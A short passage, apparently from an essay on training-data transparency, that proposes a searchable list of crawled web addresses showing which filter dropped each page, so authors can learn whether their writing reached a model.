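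A searchable list of web addresses would be more practical. Crawlers normally record the address of every page they collect, so an author could look up her own site without anyone establishing who owns the copyright. If the list also showed which filter had dropped a page, she could find out whether her writing had reached the model.
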